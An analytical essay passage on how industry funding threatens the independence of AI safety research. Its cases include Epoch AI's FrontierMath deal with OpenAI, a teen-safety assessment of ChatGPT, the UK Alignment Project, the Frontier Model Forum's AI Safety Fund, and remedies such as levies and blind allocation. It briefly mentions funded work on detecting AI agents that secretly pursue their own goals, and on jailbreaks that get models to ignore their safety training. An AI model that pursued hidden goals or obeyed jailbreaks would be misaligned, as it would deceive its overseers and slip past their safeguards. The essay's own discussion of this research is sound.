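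In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch AI had withheld information from the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", according to Meyer (2025). Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI hadn't solved in advance, which Epoch AI was still preparing.

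Epoch AI failed to inform both the mathematicians and the people who read about o3's score. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to write problems for an AI company, or asked for more money, but they never had the chance. Readers could reasonably have assumed that no AI company had seen the answers. A paragraph published in November 2024 would have informed both groups. OpenAI's contract only partly explains this omission, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, without naming it.

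OpenAI's ownership was a different kind of problem that no announcement could have solved. OpenAI had 250 problems with solutions that Google did not have. A company can benefit from such a set without training on it, by testing successive versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's score could therefore be accurate but not comparable with a rival's.

The 50 reserved problems help with this, but they are only a rough check. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on a sample of 50. Epoch AI could therefore detect a score that came mostly from memorised answers, but it would probably miss an advantage of a few points. OpenAI was also due to receive the text of these problems, so in principle it could have paid mathematicians to solve them.

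None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. OpenAI borrowed credibility because o3 appeared to have succeeded on an independent benchmark that OpenAI had no access to, but OpenAI owned the benchmark and had most of the answers. Epoch AI's promise to disclose industry sponsorship and data agreements to contributors and the public dates from this affair. The promise fixes the disclosure problem but did not change OpenAI's ownership of the 300 problems, and OpenAI later commissioned a harder set.

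### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, apps and other media for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test chatbots for safety, as crash tests do for cars. The institute has a budget of $20 million a year, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). In its launch announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as funders, along with several financiers and the Walton Family Foundation. The institute's list of funders, in *We're crash-testing AI*, gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

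*How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out the institute's rules. The institute asks a company for information before testing its product, and finishes the assessment whether or not the company replies. It shows the company the findings before publication and considers corrections of fact, but the company can't approve or edit the text. Current employees of funders can't join the board of advisers, though former executives of AI companies can, and one adviser used to run search and AI at Google. The testers use accounts set up as a child's or teenager's when possible. These accounts require no special permission, so a company can't end the testing by withdrawing access, although it could stop giving money.

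A hard case for the rules came in August 2026, when OpenAI launched protections for users aged 13 to 17. The institute had tested ChatGPT with a set of prompts earlier that summer and repeated them after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), it reported that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but missed more than one in four cases in which it should have directed a teenager to crisis help. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent got an alert. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk", the worst of its five grades, and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

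*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute suspected that alerts depend on an account's history, because it received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Both explanations fit the lack of alerts on new accounts. Testing accounts that had been linked for a few days but had little history would help distinguish between them.

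Whichever explanation is right, the OpenAI Foundation's money did not get OpenAI a lenient rating. The product could fail the assessment, OpenAI couldn't stop publication, and readers could learn about the money from the assessment itself or from the Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That is good evidence of independence in this case, but it can't show that funding never affects a grade. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists Anthropic's Claude as a moderate risk, and lists Google's AI search features and xAI's Grok, whose makers are not among the listed funders, as unacceptable. The products differ too much for a few grades to show whether funding affected them, and Common Sense Media published the Claude and Grok ratings before it launched the institute.

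The blogger John Gruber (2026) wished the institute luck but was "skeptical about the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". He was responding to Geoffrey Fowler, a former newspaper columnist who had joined the institute. Fowler had written that funders get no say over what it publishes, and that he hadn't let Jeff Bezos's ownership of *The Washington Post* affect his criticism of Amazon. The comparison is partly fair, but a donor can drop a charity much more easily than an owner can drop a newspaper.

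Common Sense Media's political work gives critics a stronger argument. In January 2026 it and OpenAI merged their competing California ballot measures on children's use of chatbots into one that both supported. The two had often been opponents. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. In March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, told Hendrix that the institute would not do advocacy. But its parent organisation had formed a political alliance with a company whose products the institute grades.

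The campaign for the measure also borrowed credibility from child-safety organisations. A group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked them for support without telling them that OpenAI was funding the coalition, according to reporting by the *San Francisco Standard* that Gizmodo summarised in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a public form for California's campaign-finance regulator, gives the coalition's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI", but the child-safety organisations had no reason to look there.

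### Jeffrey Epstein and MIT

If a patron has no product for researchers to test, no finding can justify the trust he gains from supporting them, so all of that trust is borrowed from the researchers.

The financier Jeffrey Epstein made ten donations to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 2002 and 2017, according to an investigation by a law firm MIT hired, *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020). MIT News puts the total at $850,000. He gave $750,000 of it after his 2008 conviction for sex crimes, while he was trying to repair his reputation. The money went to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, the engineer Seth Lloyd and Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab.

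Three senior MIT administrators agreed to Epstein's gifts on condition that they stayed anonymous and that he did not publicise them, MIT Technology Review reported. MIT had no policy on controversial donors. It recorded the gifts as anonymous, but Epstein advertised his links with the university online and in press releases, according to the Associated Press' *Epstein gave $850,000 to MIT, visited 9 times, report finds* (2020). He also took credit for millions of dollars that Bill Gates and Leon Black had given to the Media Lab, according to Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020). The investigators found nothing improper about Gates's and Black's donations.

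Keeping Epstein's donations anonymous protected MIT from embarrassment for a while, but it did little to stop him from borrowing MIT's credibility, because he could tell people about them himself. It also kept the public from learning what MIT's officials knew about him. Naming him openly would have let people object sooner, but it would also have advertised the association he wanted. MIT could have avoided both problems only by refusing the money, even if all the research he funded was excellent.

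### Disclosure as a remedy

Disclosure is a popular answer to conflicts of interest because it takes little effort and nobody has to give anything up. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, sets out the conditions for it to work. Recipients must be able to estimate how much the conflict has affected what they hear and correct for it, and they must also correct for any harm the disclosure itself does.

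In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors correct for company funding. They gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and randomly varied how rigorous each trial was (high, medium or low) and what its summary said about funding. Some summaries named a drug company and others the National Institutes of Health, a US government funder. The doctors recognised better methods, but if a company had paid for a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down strong trials about as much as weak ones.

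Cochrane's review of sponsored studies gives a rationale for discounting every company-funded trial equally, crude as that looks: good methods on paper don't remove the reason for doubt. But careful researchers who take company money then get less reward for being careful, because readers discount their work whatever they do.

Two other experiments found no clear discount. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. Some summaries left out the funding, some named the funder, and some also listed the authors' financial ties. Compared with no disclosure, doctors' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties. Either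 difference could easily be chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect only a large effect.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Those who saw that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and those who didn't rated it at 4.76. Although the psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, they apparently did not apply this concern to the summary they read.

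The experiments may disagree because the doctors were told different things about them. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) points out that participants in the study by Kesselheim and colleagues had been told it was about funding disclosure. The French and Dutch doctors knew only that the researchers wanted to see how doctors interpreted research. If that explains the difference, a funding line at the bottom of a page will have little effect on readers unless something draws their attention to it.

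Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had some participants advise others who were guessing the value of a jar of coins. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the guess was high. Advisers exaggerated more when this incentive was disclosed, and guessers who knew about it did not discount the advice enough.

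In a made-up example of how the two effects combine, the jar holds $18. An adviser whose incentive is secret suggests $22, and the guesser takes off $2 and guesses $20. An adviser whose incentive is public suggests $27, and the guesser takes off $5 and guesses $22. Disclosure made the guesser more sceptical, but the extra $3 discount didn't offset the $5 increase in the adviser's suggestion, so the error grew from $2 to $4.

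Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect listeners to apply, or because they feel free to push harder after giving fair warning. Cain and colleagues examined both mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Guessers discount too little partly because people struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an older experiment that Cain describes, people worked out a date from the digits of their phone number and then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their estimates shifted towards this meaningless date.

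Unlike advisers in a game with coins, real advisers can lose their reputations, and some experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are unconvinced by the more favourable experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Bias in medicine is often unintentional, and advice is much harder to discount when the doctor sincerely believes it.

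The evidence is also mixed on American laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. After a similar federal law, average payments barely changed, and companies paid more to fewer doctors.

Deliberate exaggeration should be less common in safety research than in private advice, because researchers publish their findings, rivals can sometimes repeat the tests, and anyone who wants a long career in the field has a reputation to protect. Still, a researcher who has published a careful funding statement may feel that they have given readers fair warning, and so be less inclined to ask whether the lab should have chosen the questions.

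A useful disclosure would give the terms as well as the funder's name: who picked the topic, who owns the data, who saw the results early and who could have stopped publication. With those facts, a reader can judge whether a test could have gone against the provider. Disclosure only helps if people make it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media researchers often did not. Even complete disclosure does not reduce the provider's powers. If Epoch AI had published its whole contract in November 2024, the mathematicians could have refused to take part and readers could have treated o3's score with more care, but OpenAI would still have owned the problems.

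## Arm's-length intermediaries

An intermediary can take over powers that disclosure leaves with the provider, including the choice of who gets the resources. It works at arm's length if the provider cannot choose, reward, punish or remove the people who allocate the resources or do the research. A separate name and bank account don't establish this. Six questions help assess it, and a reader should be able to answer most of them from a fund's published rules and contracts.

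1. Who writes the call for proposals? If a lab fixes the topics first, the intermediary can only choose among answers to the lab's questions.
2. Who selects the projects? This includes the people who discard most applications at the start as well as the panel that approves the last few.
3. Who appoints and removes the selectors? Panel members with fixed terms can afford to annoy a funder. A contractor whom the lab can replace next year may be more careful.
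4. Has the provider committed the money in advance? A yearly gift may come up for renewal just after an awkward paper comes out.
5. Can the provider earmark its gift, meaning restrict it to certain projects, topics or places?
6. Who takes over if the intermediary closes? If the answer is the provider, the separation lasts only as long as the intermediary does.

A fund can do well on some of these and badly on others. A lab that writes the call for proposals but has already paid its full contribution shapes the agenda, but can't punish researchers for their findings by withholding money. A lab that renews its gift every year can, even if it had no part in writing the call.

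### What a funder can take away

Suppose Petra, the researcher in the imaginary grant, now needs £500,000 a year and one lab pays all of it. If the lab dislikes her paper and leaves, she loses all her funding. Suppose instead that five funders, including the lab, each put £2 million a year into a pool, and an intermediary divides the £10 million equally among 20 projects, including hers. If the lab leaves, Petra's grant falls by a fifth, to £400,000. The other 19 groups lose the same amount, though they may have done nothing the lab objects to.

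| Arrangement | Petra's yearly loss if the lab withdraws | What the lab must withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pays Petra directly | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| The lab supplies a fifth of the pool | £100,000 | £2 million |
| The lab supplies half of the pool | £250,000 | £5 million |
| The lab supplies a fifth of the pool, earmarked by project, and funds all of Petra's grant | £500,000 | £500,000 |
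| The lab has already paid its fifth for the next three years | Nothing for three years | It can't withdraw |

If the lab withdraws money from the pool to punish Petra, the amount she loses depends on the lab's share of the pool. Punishing her becomes more wasteful as the number of projects grows. With 20 projects, the lab has to withdraw £20 for every £1 it takes from her, whether it supplies a fifth of the pool or half. Earmarking by project removes this protection completely, because the lab can then withdraw Petra's funding alone.

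Pooling can also move the pressure from Petra to the intermediary. The intermediary's director stands to lose £2 million a year and might keep it by quietly not renewing one £500,000 grant. That would cost the intermediary nothing, since Petra's money would go to the next project on the list. Committing the money in advance removes this temptation for a while, and it helps if the director can't dismiss the selectors. The equal cut is also an assumption, because an intermediary that is £2 million short may prefer to end four projects rather than trim 20, and someone would then have to choose which four to end.

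The calculation works for cash, which is interchangeable. It doesn't work if the lab's fifth consists of early access to its own model, because the lab's departure would end projects on that model without affecting projects on other companies' models.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend and on containing them when they don't. The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers, listed in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canadian public bodies and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to over £27 million, and AISI announced the first 60 grants at the same time.

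OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money did not influence the existing selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The dates mostly support this. Applications closed in September 2025. On 27 November, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, posted that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications, found about 100 very promising ones, and was £13 to £17 million short of funding them. OpenAI joined as a funder too late to affect the call or the shortlist. It could have affected the last cut, from the shortlist to the final 60, if the reviewers had not finished when it joined.

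The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria, which is more influence than OpenAI says it used. OpenAI may never have wanted this power, but a promise not to use it would be a weaker safeguard than not having it. The institute could settle the matter by publishing its agreement with OpenAI or by stating which funders scored which applications.

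AISI's staff did most of the selecting. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* explains that staff called research sponsors judged the short first-stage applications, and the published timetable gave them about a week. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that they cut the applications from more than 800 to 101. Each remaining applicant then spent several weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor, and a panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the revised proposals. So about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came before the independent panel saw any proposals. This protects selection from the labs' influence fairly well, because no lab can fire AISI's staff, but it gives those staff a great deal of power over the field.

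They also wrote the research agenda. In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, they said they had deliberately picked areas they thought other safety researchers underrated, and that some topics had more detail because AISI or its collaborators had worked on them. Many of the questions concern debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge work too hard to check directly. Irving helped develop the theory behind it. The list was not binding, since AISI welcomed other proposals and pointed applicants to further ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

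A lab that can't pick the projects can still pick the intermediary. This is industrial selection at the level of funds. If labs support the funds whose priorities suit them, those funds will grow, even if nobody inside them changes their mind. OpenAI's stated reasons for its gift fit the agenda well. It argued that labs are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and unusual ideas. That division of labour is sensible, but a project on game theory is unlikely to embarrass OpenAI, so the gift is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a fund whose recipients regularly criticised ChatGPT.

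Some of the project's advisers have ties to labs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says seven outside experts "guide the direction and research focus". One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted in 2025. The government's announcement of OpenAI's gift listed him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which received one of the 60 grants. None of this shows that an adviser chose a project, and AISI's rules provide for conflicts of interest from the first stage. It would help to know which advisers stayed out of which discussions.

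As far as the public record shows, the other companies mostly supplied things they sell. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, and Transformer reported that Anthropic would also provide compute. The government gave no figures for Anthropic's or Microsoft's support, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the fund's resources comes from companies that build or sell AI, though it is certainly more than OpenAI's one-fifth share.

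The fund is also not fully pooled. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million was specifically for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Four Canadian projects each received $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). An earmark by country is fairly harmless because Canada doesn't profit from one result rather than another, but it shows that a backer can restrict its money to particular recipients. AISI's funding agreements are also between a recipient's institution and "the funder(s)".

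OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about a dozen grants of average size, which is about £450,000. If the money is spread across the fund, OpenAI's withdrawal would reduce each project's grant by about a fifth. If Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer OpenAI's grant, passes the money to a dozen identifiable projects, those projects could lose their entire grants. OpenAI's statement that it did not influence selection is compatible with either arrangement.

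AISI pays recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, so it holds the day-to-day power over a project, whoever supplied the funds. A large university can wait for its money, but a two-person group might struggle to.

The fund's future was less secure than its backing. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) stated in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Meanwhile, Irving and others from the team that ran the fund had left to start a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. They chose not to join a lab, partly because they might need to "yell" if they found that alignment was very difficult,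 and partly because they thought the labs' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches. AISI's notice gave no reason for the change, so it would be a guess to blame the departures. For a recipient who hoped to apply again, the effect was much the same as if a funder had withdrawn.

### A government's own agenda

When a government allocates the labs' money, it brings its own aims. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants British people and companies to use more AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, welcomed OpenAI's and Microsoft's support for the fund, saying "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it". The 2025 launch announcement described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to adoption, and alignment research as a way to remove it.

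A minister who wants wider adoption of AI can fund excellent research, since making AI trustworthy is a good way to make people trust it, but has little use for a study which concludes that hospitals should stop using a popular system. One of the fund's five criteria was whether applicants had considered how their research fitted the needs of industry or regulators, and an application had to pass all five. It is reasonable for a government to want this, but the requirement also limits which research gets funded, without any lab having to ask.

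Political priorities change as well. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on security risks (techUK, 2025). Researchers whose questions no longer fit its priorities could once have tried a funder with a different agenda. They have fewer such alternatives if labs, foundations and several governments all send their money through one list of priorities, even if the total number of funders grows.

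AISI also depends on the labs for access to the models it tests. Anthropic's refusal to provide Claude Mythos 5.1 before release showed that a company can withhold that access. There is no sign that this affected any grant. Still, a body that needs favours from the labs is not fully at arm's length from them, even if they have no power over its staff or budget.

A larger partnership will test these conditions soon. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. According to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), the government will provide £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in compute and credits as well as access to its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. On those figures the two companies could supply two-thirds of the resources.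 That share overstates their contribution if they value credits at the price customers pay, since credits cost them less to provide. But it may understate the lab's dependence on them, because if OpenAI leaves, the lab can't use Anthropic's credits to run OpenAI's models.

The biosecurity lab is supposed to be an independent nonprofit. The announcement named no director, site or start date, so the government still has time to write down who will appoint the director, who will choose the projects and what happens if a company withdraws.

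### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund first had an outside administrator, but the labs' own industry body later took over. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed that body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In October of that year, the four companies and several philanthropic funders committed more than $10 million to the new fund, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that organises collaborations on public policy, was to administer it.

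By the time Meridian started, the founders had already decided that the fund would mainly support new ways to evaluate models and "red team" them (attack them to find dangerous behaviour). They had also announced an advisory committee that would include both independent experts and experts from AI companies. The Forum presented the fund as partly fulfilling its members' promise to the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Outside testing was worth funding, and few academics could then afford to do much of it, but the companies that would be tested had chosen it as the priority.

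Meridian's first grants, in 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached, without an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes Meridian's administration as independent and says the fund would support only projects on deployed versions of models. That rule excluded research on models that a lab was still testing or using only internally. The rule may have had a practical reason, since a grant could not by itself give anyone access to an unreleased model. But it kept outside researchers focused on products the companies had already decided were fit to sell.

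In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. This gave an industry body founded by the four companies control of money for research on those companies' products, although no lab had removed Meridian and the Forum was an obvious organisation to keep the grants going. The founders could have guarded against this in 2023 by naming another nonprofit as the successor or giving the philanthropic funders a veto over the choice.

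The change of administrator did not obviously harm the next round of grants. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. They included Apollo Research, to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and FAR.AI, to measure how far attackers are ahead of models' defences. Neither project looks like a favour to the labs. However, Meridian was still in charge when the calls for proposals went out in late 2024, so these grants aren't a good test of how the Forum would write a call itself. The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers.

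The Forum has said it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. A narrow brief can be an efficient use of a small sum, but the Forum, whose members make AI products, now decides what counts as a bottleneck, and that gives it most of the influence over the agenda.

Having four labs in the fund instead of one gives less protection than the worked example might suggest. Each lab has less leverage, but all four sell similar products, and similar findings would harm them. If none of them wants research on whether chatbots make people lonelier, adding a fifth company with the same business won't help.

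### Car exhaust and alcohol

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit, has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980 with support from funders with opposing interests. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its usual funding as balanced between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor-vehicle manufacturers from around the world. If exhaust proves more dangerous than people thought, the EPA has a better case for strict limits and the manufacturers face higher costs. Each side therefore has a reason to object if HEI favours the other.

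HEI also separates commissioning research from reviewing it. Its research committee chooses and oversees the studies. A different committee, which has no part in that choice, reviews each finished study and writes a commentary that HEI publishes alongside it. The reviewers therefore have no funding decision of their own to defend. HEI does ask its sponsors, among others, for advice when it plans its research, which gives manufacturers some influence over the agenda, but that influence is open and their regulator has it too.

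A dispute over fine particles tested these arrangements in the 1990s. Harvard researchers had found that people in the most polluted of six American cities died at a 26% higher rate than people in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. When the EPA used this research to justify new limits, industry groups demanded the underlying data. Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and in 2000 a team chosen by HEI and led by Daniel Krewski put the figure at 28%. The finding was bad news for the manufacturers that provided half of HEI's funding, but because they had funded HEI, it was harder for them to dismiss the result as the work of an unfriendly regulator.

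HEI is vulnerable because government and industry fund it equally, so either can halve its budget by leaving. The arrangement therefore depends on both a government that wants the research and an industry that will pay for it.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used an intermediary to keep alcohol companies away from the science of a large trial of moderate drinking, but the arrangement failed. The trial would have assigned about 7,800 people to have one alcoholic drink a day or none, and followed them for about six years to see who had heart attacks and strokes. Five alcohol companies pledged $67.7 million of its expected $100 million cost. They gave the money to the intermediary, the Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that Congress created to raise private funds for the agency.

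In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that scientists and NIH officials had pitched the trial to alcohol companies in 2013 and 2014, before NIH invited applications for the grant. One of those scientists went on to lead the trial. An NIH working group examined the officials' emails and concluded in June that staff had sought money from the industry, had kept some of these contacts from colleagues, and appeared to have steered the grant towards a scientist they preferred. It also found that the trial was too small and too short to detect an increase in cancer. The trial could therefore have shown that a daily drink was good for the heart while missing a serious harm. NIH stopped the trial with 105 people enrolled.

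In both cases an industry's money passed through a nonprofit to scientists who did not work for the industry. The cases differed in what the companies knew when they agreed to pay. Manufacturers give HEI general support, and its committee then chooses the studies, including ones whose results may hurt the manufacturers. The alcohol companies paid for a single trial after hearing what it would test and why they might like the result, so they had no need to interfere later. The foundation did not select anything, so it could keep donors and scientists apart only after the important conversations had happened.

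Staff who wanted the alcohol trial to happen had too many roles in it, since they both looked for the money and helped shape the competition for it. At HEI, even when members of the research committee support a study, a review committee independent of them evaluates it.

AISI also looked for money when Irving advertised the funding gap in November 2025. But he did so in public, for a varied list of about 100 projects that his team had already picked, which is much safer than designing one project with a donor in mind. It could become less safe if the same labs see the shortlist every year before deciding how much to give, because selectors would learn which kinds of list bring in money.

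The NIH case also shows the limits of checking documents. The official record showed a federal agency selecting the project through a formal review process. Only emails and a newspaper investigation revealed that the process had favored one applicant. A rule requiring officials to log and publish their contacts with potential donors, starting before any call for proposals, would have exposed the problem much earlier.

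### Compulsory levies

Every arrangement described so far depends on a provider that is willing to give. A government can instead require companies to pay, so they cannot withdraw. Great Britain has tried both systems with gambling companies, and its experience shows the difference.

Under the old system, gambling operators had to contribute each year to research, prevention or treatment as a condition of their licence, but they could choose how much to give and which approved organisation to give it to. The regulator set no minimum, and some operators gave token sums. Much of the money went to a charity, GambleAware, which commissioned services and research. Some academics refused its funding because they thought a charity funded by voluntary donations from the industry could not be independent of the industry.

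A statutory levy replaced this in April 2025. Each licensed operator pays between 0.1% and 1.1% of what it wins from customers, and online companies pay the highest rate. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder and one of the Alignment Project's backers, runs the research programme. An online company that wins £100 million from its customers in a year owes £1.1 million, about £220,000 of which goes to research. It owes the same amount whatever UKRI's researchers conclude about the harm its games cause.

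The levy does well on most of the six questions. UKRI writes the calls and arranges the selection, no operator can remove its reviewers, and regulations set the payments in advance. An operator can't earmark its money for researchers it favors. If UKRI closed, the government would have to find a successor, but the duty to pay would remain. Operators also gain very little borrowed credibility from the levy, since a company can hardly boast about a payment that all its competitors have to make.

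The levy doesn't remove politics, because the government decides the rates and the split between treatment, prevention and research. It has also promised to review the system within five years. Gambling companies can't threaten a researcher, but they can still lobby ministers to reduce the levy for everyone. The government has its own interest too, since gambling duties bring in more than £3 billion a year. And the research budget rises when people lose more money, even though the programme is meant to reduce their losses.

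Since 2005 Italy's medicines agency has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend on promotion to doctors and used the money for independent research. The programme's priorities have included rare diseases and direct comparisons between existing treatments. The record of drug trials against placebos suggests that companies have little reason to run such comparisons, because a rival's product might win. A levy like this lets an agency study neglected questions without persuading a company to pay for the research, though it doesn't guarantee that the agency will choose them.

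A levy on AI companies could work in a similar way. At Britain's lowest gambling rate, 0.1%, a lab with £10 billion of taxable revenue would pay £10 million a year, and a fifth of that would give researchers £2 million. A country could probably apply the charge only to sales within its borders, and most of the leading labs are American, so one government acting alone would raise much less. The money also would not buy early access to an unreleased model. A government would need a separate law to give researchers that access without relying on the lab's goodwill.

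## Blind allocation

A levy stops a company from withdrawing its money, but everyone involved still knows where the money comes from. Blind allocation withholds some of that information from the provider, the selector or the recipient, so that they cannot use it to favour or please another party.

Under provider blinding, a lab doesn't know whom it funds. It can't choose a researcher because her methods suit it, drop her because it disliked her last paper, or mention her in a speech. This prevents industrial selection among the applicants and makes it harder for the lab to borrow the credibility of those it funds, at least until it finds out who they are.

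Under recipient blinding, Petra doesn't know who pays her. She may still want to please her funder, but she has to guess who it is, so she has less reason to change her question or go easy on a particular company's model.

Under selector blinding, the people who choose the projects don't know what result the provider would like, so they can't protect next year's donation by passing over a proposal the provider would dislike, as the director of a pooled fund might.

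Blind allocation doesn't stop a lab from choosing the topic before the blinding starts. If a lab gives $5 million for research on "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), the fund will support research on that topic even if the lab never learns the researchers' names.

Much of the theory comes from Christopher Robertson, an American law professor. In *Blinding as a Solution to Institutional Corruption*, Robertson separates three things a funder does when it pays an expert: it subsidises the work, selects the person who does it, and leads that person to identify with the funder. Blinding keeps the subsidy and removes the other two. It suits cases where banning the funding is unrealistic, and unlike disclosure or professional integrity, it doesn't depend on people noticing a bias and correcting for it.

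### Anonymised review and lotteries

Anonymised peer review hides applicants from reviewers. In the Villum Experiment, a Danish funding scheme that Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025) studied in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, reviewers judge highly standardised applications without knowing who wrote them. This can stop a reviewer from favouring a famous name, but the reviewer may know exactly who is paying and what the payer hopes to hear. Reviewers can also still prefer some topics to others, as DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* notes. (DORA is an initiative to reform how institutions assess research.)

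A lottery removes the selector's discretion without requiring that information be hidden from anyone. DORA recounts that Athens filled political offices by lot to make bribery impossible, and that Venice used lotteries in choosing its doge to limit the influence of wealthy clans.

Modern research funders usually combine the draw with a review. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws at random from the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy among the funders that have done this.

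The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, introduced a partial lottery for its small grants in 2022. About 60% of applicants in each round have passed the quality threshold and entered the draw. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%, and those of Black or Black British background received 3%, up from 2%. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research the grants produced.

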